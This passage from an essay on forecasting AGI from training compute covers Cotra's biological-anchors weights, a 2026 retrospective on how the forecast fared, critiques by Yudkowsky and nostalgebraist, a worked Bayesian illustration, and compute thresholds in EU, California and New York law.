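Another argument for modest hardware is that models gain less and less as they get larger. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, reports on a simulation by Gundlach, Lynch and others at MIT, who call AI systems built with limited resources "meek models". They compared the models of a developer whose computing budget grows 3.6-fold each year with models trained for $1,000. The developer's lead grew for about five years, then steadily shrank.

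The Chinchilla formula shows why this could happen. A developer who trains a model with 10^22 FLOP, or one GPU-year, gets an avoidable loss of 0.45. Another who uses 10^27 FLOP gets 0.08, a gap of 0.37. If better hardware and algorithms gave both developers the equivalent of a thousand times as much computation, their avoidable losses would fall to 0.155 and 0.026. The gap would shrink to about 0.13, although one developer would still have 100,000 times as much computation as the other.

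But a small gap in loss can matter a lot. Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most words are easy to predict. If the last few hundredths of loss reflect the ability to follow a long proof or find a mistake in a program, the larger model could do valuable work that the smaller one can't. The formula describes one kind of network trained on one kind of text, and nobody has tested whether it holds for AGI.

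The calculation also assumes that both developers benefit equally from new algorithms. Gundlach and Lynch's later study of algorithmic progress suggests that they don't, because the most important improvements helped developers with more computation far more. The smaller developer would then catch up more slowly, and perhaps not at all while such improvements continue.

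## How should a forecaster weigh estimates that differ so widely?

The estimates so far run from 10^24 FLOP, for one human childhood, to 10^41, for all of animal evolution. A forecaster who can't tell which is right can give each one a probability and then work out when developers could afford that amount of computation. Cotra did this in 2020. The probabilities she gave the estimates have held up fairly well, but her forecast of how fast computation would become available has not.

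### Cotra's weights

Cotra asked which anchor best describes the least computation that would train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
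| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than evolution | no estimate | 10% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% in the medium-horizon row, so the middle of the combined distribution is probably near 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Cotra began with the long-horizon network, which she called a naive default view that errs on the cautious side. She gave an 80% chance that it or something less demanding would work. It could fail because gradient descent gets stuck among poor models, or because the true requirement is larger than she estimated, but she saw no strong reason to be confident of either. She could understand someone putting the chance at a third, but not much lower.

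She gives "more than evolution" 10% because 10^41 FLOP is so much compute. It would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than any that existed in 2020, on far more data than the usual trends call for. Hardly any expert has thought about what such a run could do, so she doubts that anyone can be confident it would fail. She considers 25% defensible too, but can't see a case for 50%. The hypothesis covers any training run of about that size, so it doesn't depend on whether a literal rerun of evolution would happen to produce intelligence.

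The remaining weights are closer to guesses, and Cotra says people's intuitions about them may differ. She favoured the medium horizon because she expected researchers to find ways to shorten the wait for feedback. Cutting a wait of several months to hours or days is a reduction of two or three orders of magnitude, while cutting it to seconds or minutes is a reduction of five or six.

### From an amount to a date

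*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* lists the three further guesses used to produce a date: how fast computation gets cheaper, how fast algorithms improve, and how much a company or government will spend on one training run. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. If the compute required was more than evolution's total, she assumed transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

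The first and third guesses determine how much physical computation a developer can use. Multiplying that by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year gives effective compute. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the waiting time is

**years = orders of magnitude still to go ÷ log10(yearly growth)**

Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon median was 11 orders of magnitude higher. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, it will take about 20 years to reach that median.

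### How the forecast fared

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited the forecast in February 2026, relying on John Crox's 2025 review of a related model by Tom Davidson. Crox compared the growth rates Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections from companies' plans. The assumed figure for physical computation below is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

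| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but did not account for longer training runs. Algorithmic progress makes up about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

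Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold a year because researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

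These considerations were reasonable, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander says that measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks, and that by 2020 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on AlexNet. Improvements that depend on scale, which do little for a model as small as AlexNet, may also explain part of the error.

Davidson's 2023 model takes its compute requirement from the anchors but adds the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model, the date became 2030.

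That result shouldn't count as a successful prediction yet, because Alexander judges it against what other forecasters now expect, and they could all be wrong. The compute requirement also matters in Davidson's model. In its online version, raising growth to about 12-fold a year moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, in terms of 2022 algorithms, brings it forward to late 2028. The lower requirement is based on an estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is hard to check.

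### Why one growth rate mattered more than the anchors

The dates below assume constant growth from GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra's own dates are later, partly because spending in her model grows more slowly once it takes up a noticeable share of the economy. The 2052 in the last row matches her median only by coincidence.

| Amount needed | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10^28 | 2028 | 2024 |
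| Short horizon, 10^31 | 2034 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon, 10^38 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

The anchors still matter, since at the slower rate the short and long horizons give dates twelve years apart. But Cotra spread her probability across the anchors, so an error in one of them had a limited effect on her forecast. Alexander finds that keeping only the medium-horizon network would barely change her dates, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

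She didn't spread her probability over growth rates in the same way. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. An error in a growth rate affects every anchor and compounds each year. After six years, growth of 10.7-fold a year produces about 700 times as much effective compute as growth of 3.6-fold a year. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, because the whole table spans 13 years at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one.

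The short-horizon anchor could still be right, because even at the faster growth rate, effective compute doesn't reach that anchor's median until 2027. Alexander thinks the shortest horizons have already been ruled out, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But those measurements, made by the research organisation METR, are of how long a task a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon length is how long training has to wait for useful feedback. A model that learned from quick feedback may still be able to complete long tasks.

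A forecaster can also accept every input and still reject the result. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put predictions from a forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. With inputs from superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly in the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median answer of 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, or may not have worked out what their own beliefs about computing implied.

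### What Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist got right

Yudkowsky objected to using biology at all, since the computation an AGI needs depends on what its designers know. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he compares the method to predicting AGI from the brain's power use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected AGI to arrive when computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and machines use energy too differently for that figure to predict when AGI will arrive, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. He thinks forecasters rely on the brain's computation because they can measure it, even though it doesn't show how much an AGI would need.

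The comparison shows that matching one of the brain's resources needn't produce a mind, but it doesn't show that computation is as poor a guide as electricity. Since 2020, models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation to train them, and Alexander counts this in Cotra's favour. He also finds that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected to upset the forecast hasn't appeared.

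The closest thing to a paradigm shift has been the use of more computation when a model answers a question, which sped up progress from about 2024, but Alexander considers it too small to count. One could reply that it made computation after training more important, and Cotra's model considered only training. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's estimate of 2052 was probably too late. He argued that if existing methods took until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. Instead, existing methods have improved faster than Cotra expected.

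The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model amounted mostly to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, someone can eventually afford any amount, even enough to repeat evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one is still useful because it estimates when there will be enough computation. So far, developers have overtaken Cotra's schedule without needing decades of further hardware progress.

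Almost in passing, nostalgebraist also pointed out that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had relied on one paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be the more important criticism. Alexander concludes that nostalgebraist was right in spirit, because a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has studied carefully.

Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method, but he uses it only to set rough limits. The record since 2020 supports that use more than it supports using the method to predict a precise date.

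### An illustration with an even spread of belief

To illustrate with simple arithmetic, suppose a forecaster trusts none of the anchors and spreads belief evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude from 10^23 to 10^41 FLOP, the compute needed using 2020 algorithms. Each order of magnitude then gets a probability of about 5.6%.

Take 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a frontier training run, and assume that algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years:

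5 × 10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 4 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms

This covers 6.6 of the 18 orders of magnitude, so the forecaster started with a 36% chance that enough compute for AGI would be available by 2026. How that probability should change depends on whether AGI has appeared, and on how likely researchers were to find it if they already had enough compute.

| What the forecaster believes | Chance that 4 × 10^29 is enough | Median requirement in 2020 terms |
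|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 36% | 10^32 |
| No AGI yet, and researchers would certainly have found it | 0% | 2 × 10^35 |
| No AGI yet, and researchers had a 90% chance of finding it | 5% | 9 × 10^34 |
| No AGI yet, and researchers had a 30% chance of finding it | 29% | 10^33 |
| Current systems are AGI | 100% | 2 × 10^26 |

In the second row, the 36% is spread over the remaining 11.4 orders of magnitude, so each now gets 8.7%. The failure so far raises the amount of computation AGI seems to need, but also the chance that each further order of magnitude will be enough. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the chance of AGI in the next year is about 9%, compared with less than 6% for a typical year under the starting belief. At 3.6-fold growth, the chance for the next year is 5%.

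The absence of AGI is much weaker evidence if the right design is still unknown, as someone who agrees with Byrnes that AGI needs a new algorithm would believe. With a 30% chance of discovery, the forecaster's 36% falls only to 29%. The calculation favors that view because it assumes the same chance of discovery for every amount of computation, including amounts that people could afford decades ago.

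If current systems already qualify as AGI, the median requirement of 2 × 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. This would put AGI at the upper end of a small-scale search. But the calculation leaves out the evidence from earlier models. A forecaster who thinks that systems with a tenth of current systems' effective compute weren't AGI has to put the requirement between 4 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. The median is then about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms, or 16,000 GPU-years. Judging the latest model to be an AGI is therefore poor evidence that AGI needs little computation.

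The starting range also affects the answer. Extending the range down to 10^20 raises the initial chance from 36% to 46%, and extending it up to 10^46, to allow for luck in evolution, lowers the chance to 29%. The rate of algorithmic progress matters at least as much. With Cotra's 1.3-fold progress, the initial chance is 24%, and with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it is 54%. Effective compute is a simplification when algorithmic improvements depend on scale.

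### Laws that count training compute

These probabilities matter for laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then has to assess and reduce those risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million and 10^26 about $220 million.

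The lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP for training an AGI is a tenth of the EU's threshold. The largest small-scale search would use about a thirtieth of the threshold, and Byrnes's lowest estimate for training, 6 × 10^20 FLOP, is less than a ten-thousandth. California's law also applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small group that discovered AGI would be exempt from them even if it used more computation. The law counts a model's original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention computation used on candidates that an outer search rejects. A company could therefore use 10^27 FLOP to find a design and still fall below the threshold if the final run took 10^24.

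People who take a low-compute discovery seriously see this as a large gap, especially if tens of thousands of groups could use the design, as Byrnes expects. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. Even without a new kind of algorithm, a fixed threshold would miss more abilities over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. But lowering the threshold to 6 × 10^20 FLOP would cover anyone who ran a single H100 for three weeks, and regulators could hardly check them all.

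Others think such a discovery is unlikely enough for thresholds to remain useful, as Cotra's 5% weight on the lifetime anchor would suggest. If the most valuable algorithms work best at large scale, as Josephson argues, the most capable models will keep coming from large training runs. A company that learned of a better algorithm would probably also use it in a much bigger run, which the rules would cover. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulating computation is practical because governments can detect and count chips, and only a few companies make the advanced ones.

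In the illustration, a forecaster who thinks researchers had a 30% chance of finding a sufficient design puts the chance that someone could train an AGI with less compute than the EU threshold at 21%. A forecaster who thinks they had a 90% chance puts it at 4%. A 4% chance may justify treating compute thresholds as a reasonable filter, while at 21%, regulators need another way to notice a dangerous model. EU law provides one by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, but the Commission must first find out that the model exists.
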